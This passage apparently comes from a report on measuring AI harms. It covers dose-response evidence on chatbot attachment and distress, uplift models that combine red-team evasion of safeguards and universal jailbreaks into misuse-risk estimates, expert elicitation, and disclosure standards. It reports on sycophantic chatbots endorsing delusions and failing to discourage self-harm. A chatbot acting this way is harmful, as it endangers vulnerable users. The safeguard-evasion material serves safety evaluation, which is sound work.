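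Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rose to one extra case for every 11 people when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking version against policy debates with a cold one. The classification is based on trends in people's ratings over a month and is not a clinical diagnosis.

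The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. The difference between the relationship-seeking and cold versions of the AI was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average differences. But both groups used AI, so comparing them cannot show whether using AI is better than not using it. A month of emotional conversations also made no measurable difference to emotional health compared with the single-session group, which is the closest to a group without AI, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

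Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but this personalisation had little effect on most outcomes. At least over a month of short conversations, it did not make the amount of use a much less reliable measure of dose.

Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their +0.28 setting. Commercial models may therefore be fairly close to the intensity that produces the most attachment. A developer that tested only an extremely warm version, assuming it was the worst case, would underestimate the attachment its ordinary product causes.

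### Severe harm and vulnerable users

Kirk and colleagues varied only one kind of dose, intensity, across a full range. Everyone in their month-long trial had the same schedule, totalling less than three and a half hours of conversation, so the trial cannot show how effects change with minutes of use a day. Some use outside trials is far heavier than this. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT that ran to nearly 1,800 pages, though one case cannot show what the chatbot contributed.

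The trial was also too small to measure rare, severe harm. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. Since none of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reported harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1,500 people in a million. This bound applies only to reported harm, and someone in serious trouble might not press the button.

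Vulnerable people could be badly affected without noticeably changing the averages. If 1% of participants were highly vulnerable, each intensity level would have had about four. Even if their emotional health fell by a full standard deviation, the group's average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the reported interval. The trial also excluded anyone under 18. Kirk and colleagues say that reports of mental-health crises suggest vulnerable users may be directly harmed in ways that their general sample did not show.

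### Why the shape of the curve matters

Researchers usually study doses large enough to have a visible effect, while most people get much smaller ones. Suppose 100 units of some exposure harm an extra 10% of people, and 100 million people each get 1 unit. The number harmed depends on how the risk changes with exposure between 0 and 100 units.

| Shape of the curve | Extra risk at 1 unit | People harmed out of 100 million |
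|---|---|---|
| Steep at first (risk grows with the square root of the dose) | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| Straight line | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Quadratic (risk grows with the square of the dose) | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| Threshold above 1 unit | 0 | 0 |

All four curves predict the same harm at 100 units, so a study at that dose cannot show which is right. A study at 1 unit could, but if 1% of people suffer the harm anyway, it would need about 160,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra 0.1% predicted by the straight line. Intermediate doses are more practical. At 50 units, the straight line predicts 5% extra harm and the quadratic curve predicts 2.5%. A trial with several hundred people could begin to distinguish between these, though the curve could still bend somewhere below 50 units.

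Radiation regulators have had to estimate the harm from low doses since the 1950s. They assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold below which a dose is safe. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to drop this model. The petitioners had argued that low doses are harmless or even beneficial. In May 2025 an executive order directed the commission to reconsider the model and adopt fixed limits within 18 months. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* objects that the order cited no supporting evidence and was not a response to new data. It argues more broadly that whoever sets the default assumption largely determines the conclusion.

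Assuming that harm rises in proportion to use is a weaker default for AI than for radiation, where there is at least a physical argument for it, since even a single particle can damage DNA. Nothing comparable suggests that one minute with a chatbot carries a hundredth of the risk of 100 minutes. Parikh and colleagues expect that some uses of AI will help people at moderate levels and harm them at extremes. If so, a proportional estimate would count harm where there was benefit. But assuming a threshold without evidence is worse, because it lets a developer treat light use as harmless without studying it. Until someone measures how harm varies with use, estimates should give results under several possible relationships, even if they range from zero to a million people harmed.

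### The toxicologist's benchmark dose

To rely less on the unknown end of the curve, toxicologists choose a modest level of harm, often 10% extra risk, and estimate the dose that causes it, called the benchmark dose. Extra risk is the increase in the share affected, divided by the share who would have been unaffected without exposure.

EPA's *Draft Benchmark Dose Modeling Results for o-Dichlorobenzene* (2026) includes a small example. Researchers had groups of ten male mice breathe an industrial chemical at 0, 2, 4 or 8 parts per million (ppm) for 13 weeks, and looked for a change in the lining of the nose. They found it in 0, 3, 8 and 8 mice. The model that EPA selected gives the probability of the change at dose d as

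P(d) = 1 − e^(−0.246d)

Setting P(d) to 0.1 and solving gives a benchmark dose of 0.43 ppm. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is 0.29 ppm.

The lower limit on the dose is the cautious one because a smaller harmful dose means a more dangerous chemical, so it serves the same purpose as an upper bound on harm. Regulators generally start from this limit and divide it by safety factors, commonly 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for people who are unusually sensitive.

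The choice of curve still matters. Across all the curves that EPA fitted, the lower limit ranged from 0.018 to 0.802 ppm, a 45-fold difference, although the software flagged the curves at both extremes as questionable. Among the curves it classified as viable, the best estimates ranged from 0.43 to 1.82 ppm, but the lower limits ranged only from 0.20 to 0.29 ppm. This lower sensitivity to the choice of curve is a good reason to report the lower limits. However, all of these benchmark doses were below 2 ppm, the lowest dose that any exposed mouse received, so they still rely on some extrapolation.

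A developer could report a chatbot's effects in the same form:

> With 95% confidence, it takes at least 40 minutes of companionship chat a day to make an extra 10% of adults dependent on Model M within six months.

Readers could compare that with the time they or their children spend on it. To support the statement, the developer would need data from several levels of use, and it could not ethically assign people to levels that it expects to harm them. A curve that rises and then falls, like the one for attachment, can reach the 10% level at two doses, and the developer should report the lower one. For suicide or psychosis, a 10% benchmark would be far too high. It would have to be something like one case in 100,000, and estimating that dose from small studies would again depend on a guess about the curve's shape.

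### Harms without a denominator

Reports of harm are easier to collect than trial data, but counting them doesn't show how often AI use leads to harm. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more harms, reporting more of them or using AI twice as much. Self-driving cars are a rare exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

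Even where data exist, people can disagree about which measure of AI use to divide the number of harms by. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting every output of the system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient visit in which the system is active. If a hospital records 10 injuries in a month with 100,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 visits, the injury rate is 0.01% per output, 0.2% per decision or 1% per visit. As Santoro also points out, none of these rates would show that AI caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with care given without AI.

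The 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues published in September 2026 can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they have no denominator. People described harm to their own mental health (95 reports) or to someone else's (90) on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians read the accounts and found clear descriptions of delusions in 102. The chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Four reports from relatives or others described a death by suicide.

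Dividing the 185 reports by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would not give a meaningful rate of harm, because most people who come to harm will never have heard of the website, some reports concern other chatbots, and nobody verified the accounts. The share with delusions, 55%, describes people who chose to report, not everyone who was harmed. The questions also affected the results. Earlier psychiatric diagnoses appear in 55% of first-hand reports but 9% of second-hand ones, where the form had no question about them.

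The reports also cannot show whether heavier use is more dangerous. The clinicians found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts, or 23%. If 5% of all chatbot users were intensive users, the odds of intensive use would be more than five times as high among the people reporting harm, a strong association. If the share were 23%, there would be no association. Nobody knows the true share, and some people may have used a chatbot intensively without mentioning it.

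Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, because the median length of use was 12 months among the 64 accounts that reported it. This is weak evidence, since many people who came to no harm have also used chatbots for a year. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signals, not as evidence of prevalence or cause. The findings are still valuable because they show evaluators which conversations to test and which harms to look for in larger studies.

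### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, so it has a denominator for calculating rates of harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
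| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicidal planning, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

In August 2026, NPR multiplied the 0.15% by 900 million weekly users and estimated that more than 1.35 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent. This assumes the share stayed the same as the user base grew and OpenAI replaced its models, but OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, reports that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies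 in about 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. It gives no new figure for how many users are in distress.

OpenAI published the shares without intervals, but detection errors are probably a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false positive rate is low. For example, if 0.05% of users are truly in crisis, an automated detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 0.14% of users. Fewer than a third of those flagged would be in crisis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, but it did not publish the error rates needed to correct the figures.

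A weekly share also doesn't determine the yearly share. If the same 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would be 0.15%. If they were different users each week, it would be 7.8%.

These are signs of distress, not harms that ChatGPT caused. Some people turn to it because they are already in crisis, and some may find it helpful. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, researchers would need the rate of distress among similar people who use it less or not at all.

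The figures can still help to interpret trends. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used them to estimate how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. News-based databases were little help. In one, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, mostly because two of the new entries described whole platforms instead of individual cases.

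Estimates based on OpenAI's shares, user numbers and test results put the rise in harmful conversations at 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which people sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Each conversation was probably becoming safer, although someone who saw only the count of harmful conversations could have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

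The direction of that trend is more believable than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's share for late 2025 to every chatbot and to both years. They also took the failure rates from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent ordinary use, so both totals are probably too high. Because this error affects both years, it would cancel out of the trend if ordinary conversations improved as much as difficult ones. OpenAI's self-harm results give some support for that assumption. GPT-5's failure rate in the company's tests fell by about 61% between the August and October 2025 versions, and the company estimated a 65% fall in real use. With rough allowances for error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, which is far from conclusive.

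### Studies that could measure the curve

A cohort study would follow people over time and record their AI use before any harm appears. Parikh and colleagues outline one on depression in 13- to 17-year-olds. Researchers would recruit teenagers never diagnosed with depression, track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and phone logs, and count new cases with a standard questionnaire or a clinical diagnosis. They would also record each teenager's earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships.

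A low mood may lead to more chatting, and more chatting may affect mood, so the analysis would have to account for both directions. Marginal structural models, one of the methods that Parikh and colleagues recommend, do this by giving more weight to people whose use was unexpected given their history, such as a cheerful teenager who suddenly starts chatting for hours. In the weighted sample, past mood no longer predicts use. The method works only if the researchers have measured everything important that influences both use and mood.

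A cohort study of a few thousand people could detect a moderate effect on depression. If 5% of light users and 7.5% of heavy users become depressed within a year, a study with about 1,500 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting effects on severe harms would take far more people. For a condition that newly affects 3 in 10,000 people each year, detecting a doubling would take nearly 80,000 people in each group.

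A case-control study is better suited to such rare outcomes. Researchers would compare patients newly admitted for psychosis with similar people without it, looking at how much each group had used chatbots before the symptoms began. The Human Line Project's reports lack this comparison. If 5% of the comparison group were heavy users, about 500 patients and 500 others would be enough to detect a doubling of the odds. Chat logs would be better evidence than people's memories, especially the memories of those who have been severely ill, and would help show whether heavy use began before the illness or was an early symptom of it.

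Changes to a product, such as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, can serve as natural experiments. Suppose mental-health emergencies among GPT-4o's regular users fell from 12 to 8 per 10,000 after it was retired, while those among users of other models fell from 10 to 9. The extra fall of 3 per 10,000 would be an estimate of the effect of the retirement, if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Losing a familiar chatbot might upset people who were attached to it, so data from the first few weeks could be misleading. The sycophantic update of April 2025 would be harder to study because OpenAI released ChatGPT's new memory feature in the same month.

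Companies could also run their own, safer experiments by randomly reducing how much some people use AI. OpenAI already reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. If it sent extra reminders to a random half of willing users, and that half chatted ten minutes less a day than the other, any later difference in wellbeing between the halves would show the effect of those ten minutes, provided the reminders didn't affect wellbeing in any other way. Detecting a change as small as 0.02 standard deviations would take about 40,000 people in each half, which is impractical for a university but not for a company with 900 million weekly users.

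Most of these studies depend on records that only the companies hold. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data with independent researchers under privacy protections, and to set up registries of AI exposure like those that track the side effects of medicines. Researchers could then at least find out how many people use a chatbot for several hours a day, which would make the existing reports of harm much easier to interpret.

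## Carrying a capability bound through to a risk threshold

Researchers can study harm to chatbot users by following the users, but they cannot follow attackers in the same way. To estimate the risk of misuse, they instead multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the expected number of deaths a year with the model minus the expected number without it. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and Model M raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year, so the model contributes 100. In most years nobody would die, but the average includes the rare years in which an attack succeeds.

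An uplift trial measures only the change in the chance of success. If Model M also led ten more people to try, expected deaths would be 400 a year, but the risk ratio in a trial would still be 2.

### A model based on attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops this chain into an uplift model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, a developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, and wants to show that the safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold. The attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

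The developer works through five steps:

1. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the harm per success and how long novices persist before giving up. They also draw a curve for the chance of success after any given amount of time without the assistant.
2. Using the results of capability tests, the experts draw a second curve for novices who have a version of the assistant that refuses nothing.
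3. A red team tries to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. Red-team members keep their accounts when they would have been banned, but the developer adds the time that a real attacker would lose.
4. The developer shifts the second curve to allow for the lost time. If a month of unrestricted help gives a novice a 0.1% chance of success, and getting the same help past the safeguards takes two extra months, the safeguarded assistant gives a 0.1% chance after three months.
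5. The developer averages each curve over the times that novices persist, multiplies by attempts and harm, and subtracts the result without the assistant from the result with the safeguarded one.

The table applies these steps to Model M with invented figures. It assumes ten attempts a year, 10,000 deaths per success, and two months of evasion for every month of help.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success without AI | Success with unrestricted Model M | Success with safeguarded Model M |
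|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Average | | 0.14% | 0.95% | 0.19% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 140 | 950 | 190 |

The safeguards reduce Model M's contribution from 810 expected deaths a year to 50. All 50 come from the tenth of novices who persist for a year, so a red team that gave up after a month would provide little evidence about them. The estimate of 50 is also sensitive to small errors because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the most persistent novices had a 2% chance of succeeding with the safeguarded model instead of 1.5%, the contribution would double to 100.

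The uplift model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, and that novices make the same requests with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them conservative. They describe the model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

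The uplift model can also help a developer decide how quickly it must respond when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets any request past the safeguards. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still needed time to carry out an attack, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be fast enough. This reasoning fails for attacks that take only a few days or a few requests.

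### Asking experts what a test score means

Experts have to supply most of the numbers in such a model. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts could do this for one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance that the group would succeed at this step without AI.

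The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking problems. The fastest human teams had taken from 7 minutes to five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if this was the hardest task that its AI model could reliably solve. They had 15 minutes per task to write down a first estimate, discuss it in one of two panels and revise it. This procedure, called the IDEA protocol, uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings rather than to reach a consensus.

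For the easiest task, the final estimates were all between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, they were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The average of these five is 58%, at least 12 points from any expert's estimate.

The estimates split by discussion group. One group reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. The other thought that competition problems are neat and isolated, whereas real malware development involves many connected difficulties. Since members of a group heard the same arguments, the five estimates may be closer to two independent opinions. The sample was already small because the researchers had excluded two experts who misread the question.

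The experts disagreed about how much the hypothetical model's ability would help a criminal. Their answers imply a risk ratio of 1.5 to 3 relative to the 25% baseline. More testing of the model would not have resolved this disagreement, because the researchers had told everyone exactly what it could do.

A later, larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine experts estimated the factors for one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the chances of success, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Uplift trials measure chances of success, so they do not measure the factors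 the experts disagreed about most.

To cover the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures for the increase in total risk were larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

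### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

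o3's early result could mean that the danger has arrived early or that the test is a weaker sign of danger than the experts thought. The experts may have imagined that a model with that score would also have many other abilities, and o3 may have reached the score without them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a similar question about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Before seeing the results, 77 experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9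 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

These forecasters expected risk to rise less than proportionally with uplift. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. Multiplying the baseline risk by five would give 1.5%, about twice as much. One reason for the difference may be that the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what novices can achieve. An attacker would also have to do more than the trial's tasks.

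The forecasts moved closer together after participants saw the results and one another's answers. That is weak evidence that they became more accurate, since no outbreak data exist to check them against.

### Combining uncertain factors

A developer might be tempted to calculate an upper bound on risk by multiplying the upper bounds of its factors. Suppose attempts, chance of success and harm each follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of each follows a normal curve. Relative to its best estimate, each has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 3. Multiplying the three upper bounds gives 27.

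If the factors are independent, 27 is far too high for a 95% bound, because all three are unlikely to be near their upper limits at once. The standard deviation of each factor's logarithm is ln(3)/1.645, or about 0.67. The variances add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 0.67 × √3, or about 1.16. The 95th percentile of the product is e^(1.645 × 1.16), or about 6.7. The true value would exceed 27 in about one case in 460.

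But if the factors move together, so that all are high or all are low, the 95th percentile is 27. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between factors | Median of the product | Mean of the product | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.8 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 27 |

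The mean matters because a threshold for expected harm applies to the mean. A developer that multiplies three median estimates gets 1, but the expected harm is 2 if the factors are independent and more than 7 if they rise and fall together. The mean is higher because it includes rare cases in which all three factors are worse than expected.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but their calculations leave out this link. Weak elicitation is another reason, because testers who missed much of what a model can do have probably underestimated its help with every step of every attack.

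Experts' estimates of different factors are correlated too. An expert who thinks AI will greatly increase the number of attackers may also expect it to greatly increase their success. The researchers therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation that keeps each expert's answers together. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values, then repeats this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the results is the upper bound. Suppose one expert gives 1 for all three factors and another gives 3 for all three. Keeping their answers together gives a product of 27 half the time, while mixing them gives 27 one time in eight.

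Even this bound may be too low when a few attacks cause most of the damage. The ranges in these simulations describe experts' uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably underestimates total risk in such cases, and suggest modelling the extreme outcomes separately.

### Acting on the best estimate or the upper bound

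A developer needs a rule for comparing an uncertain estimate with a risk threshold. It could act when the best estimate crosses the threshold or when the upper bound does. In the trial with 153 novices, the estimated uplift ratio for a typical laboratory task was 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. If a developer's policy required new safeguards at a ratio of 2, it would have to add them under the upper-bound rule, because 2.6 is above 2, but not under the best-estimate rule, because 1.4 is below 2.

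If the logarithm of the ratio is roughly normally distributed, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the true ratio is above 2. At those odds, acting is worthwhile if leaving a dangerous model unguarded would do more than about six times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Following the best-estimate rule means waiting until the chance of danger is about 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Using the top of a 95% interval means acting once the chance reaches 2.5%, which treats a missed danger as about 39 times worse than an unnecessary restriction. The second weighting is easier to defend for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

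Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds with adequate margins of safety and want policymakers to err on the side of safety when data are limited. The drawbacks of this caution depend on the size of the study. The next table compares a harmless model, with a true ratio of 1, and a dangerous one, with a true ratio of 3. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.6 in the small study and 0.2 in the large one. If a fifth of people succeed both with and without AI, these standard errors correspond to about 22 and 200 people per group.

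| Mistake | Rule | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the harmless model | Best estimate | 12% | Less than 0.1% |
| Restricting the harmless model | Upper bound | 79% | 7% |
| Passing the dangerous model | Best estimate | 25% | 2% |
| Passing the dangerous model | Upper bound | 0.4% | Less than 0.1% |

Under the best-estimate rule, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to run a small study, which raises the model's chance of passing from 2% to 25%. If the developer ran three small studies and published only the most favourable, the chance would be 58%. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer with a harmless model has a reason to run the larger study, which raises the chance of passing from 21% to 93%.

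Larger studies are not always feasible. Evaluators would need about 3.4 times as much data to get the upper limit of 2.6 below 2 without changing the best estimate. That would require more people and more than the trial's five tasks. A small company might not be able to afford this, and restricting a harmless model also hinders the scientists who would have used it. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf".

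The upper-bound rule also gives developers an incentive to ignore sources of uncertainty. A developer that ignores the uncertainty from weak elicitation, for example, can reduce its upper bound and pass more easily than a competitor that accounts for it. A policy that uses the rule therefore has to specify which uncertainties the bound must cover.

A developer with more than one possible response can use both rules. It could turn on monitoring and commission a larger study when the upper bound crosses the threshold, but withhold the model only when the best estimate does. With an estimated ratio of 1.4 and an upper bound of 2.6, it would release Model M with extra monitoring. The precautionary safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI work in a similar way.

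### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Most developers' thresholds concern capability, such as whether a model can give novices substantial help with a known weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability or expected amount of harm. Aviation has used such limits for decades. Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite a US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

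People want to prevent harm, and capability is an imperfect guide to it. The same model is more dangerous where hospitals have weak computer security. Two abilities that seem tolerable separately may also be dangerous together. Developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not how good those safeguards must be. In the invented example, comparing the estimates with a limit of 100 extra deaths a year would show that Model M's safeguards were sufficient, if the estimates were right.

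Numerical risk estimates are also easier to prove wrong than qualitative ones. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage from ransomware tenfold and the damage stays flat, its makers have to revise it. But almost any result could fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase damage. Capability thresholds require judgements about risk too. Anyone who decides that novice uplift is intolerable has judged the risk to be too high, but without stating the numbers.

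The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Raman and colleagues point out that for rare or new catastrophes, estimates may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line. The outbreak forecasts vary this widely. If a government set a limit of 0.1% a year, the middle half of the forecasts would run from 20 times below the limit to ten times above it, so a developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing which forecaster to ask.

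Historical data do little to narrow the range. If the world went 30 years without a large biological attack, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% a year, far above most of the forecasts. Aviation regulators can compare their estimates with long records of flights and equipment failures, but no such record exists for AI-assisted catastrophes. The risk models also cover only selected scenarios, so a total below the limit may omit an important attack scenario.

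For now, the objection is strong enough that a risk estimate should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a developer can release a model. A developer can test whether its model crosses a capability threshold, though interpreting the result takes judgement, but it has no comparable way to measure how many people are planning an attack.

Risk estimates can still help set capability thresholds. A regulator could decide how much added risk is tolerable and work backwards to a test result that developers can measure. If it would accept no more than about a doubling of outbreak risk, the median answers collected by Parry and colleagues would put the limit near a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial. Other forecasters would put it elsewhere, so the regulator should publish the spread of their answers along with the limit, and revise both as new trial results come in.

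## Writing the disclosure and checking someone else's

A regulator that sets such a limit can apply it only if developers report their results in enough detail. The table shows a full disclosure for one result, the planning trial of Model M. It uses the invented success rates given earlier (30% with Model M, 27% with last year's model and 15% with a browser alone) and adds other invented details.

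| Line | Entry for Model M |
|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | Share of people whose weapons-acquisition plan passes a fixed expert rubric after two days with Model M and a web browser, minus the share with the browser alone |
| Population | US adults with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or mathematics and no laboratory biology experience |
| Proxy sample | Paid volunteers from two universities' alumni lists, standing in for people who intend harm |
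| Deployment context | Safeguards removed, web browser, no fine-tuning, people working alone and in English |
| Sample size and runs | 300 people in three random groups of 100 (Model M, last year's model, browser alone); one plan each; dropouts count as failures |
| Estimate | A gain of 15 points over the browser and 3 points over last year's model |
| Interval and method | 4 to 26 points over the browser, −10 to 16 over last year's model (95% confidence, normal formula) |
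| Upper bound and assumptions | 25 points over the browser (one-sided, 95%), if attackers use the model no better than the volunteers did. Allowing for doubt about that, the developer is 65% to 85% confident in the bound |
| Subgroups | Computing graduates 13 points (−5 to 30), other graduates 17 points (2 to 32); highest upper bound 29 points |
| Too few people to report | Over-60s (3 participants) |
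| Not tested | Laboratory technicians, biology PhDs, teams, other languages, projects longer than two days |
| Link to harm | None established, because a passing plan is not a working weapon |
| Decision rule | Add safeguards if the upper bound is above 20 points; withhold the model if the estimate is. Outcome: release with added safeguards |
| What would change the conclusion | An estimate above 20 points in a repeat of the trial |

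The developer should write most of these entries before the trial and publish the date it wrote them, to show that it didn't choose them to suit the result.

Reporting both comparisons prevents the developer from publishing only the 3-point gain. The interval for that gain also shows that the trial did not establish whether Model M helps novices more or less than last year's model did.

The line for groups with too few people lets readers distinguish a group that gained nothing from one with hardly any data. The line for untested people is just as important, but safety benchmarks often have no equivalent. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 72 specified which risks they did not cover.

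Many readers will see only one sentence of a disclosure, so the developer should write that sentence itself:

> In a two-day trial, Model M raised the share of science graduates who wrote a passing weapons plan by 15 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 26). We did not test biologists or teams.

### The STREAM standard

The most detailed published checklist for such disclosures is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, such as separate sets for human and automated graders. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for the complete version.

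The minimum for uncertainty is a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval, with the confidence level stated. Full credit also requires the number of runs. Under STREAM, a report should state what type of attacker a test is relevant to. The sample wording describes a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree.

STREAM also asks which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In the sample answer, a score below 60%, the level of untrained science students, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because a multiple-choice test is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory.

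STREAM does not require developers to state what kind of variation an interval covers. One sample entry gives a score of 47.3% with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, from ten runs. Another gives the same score with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Multiplying 8.2/√10 by 1.96 gives 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 points between the score and either end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs on the same questions. A new set of questions could change the score by much more, as in the example where Model M answered each of its 33 questions ten times. A developer could get full credit for an interval that is too narrow for most safety claims.

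STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. The first version covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risk. An uplift trial like Model M's would need further criteria, such as whether the developer reports what the comparison group could use.

### The audit of three model reports

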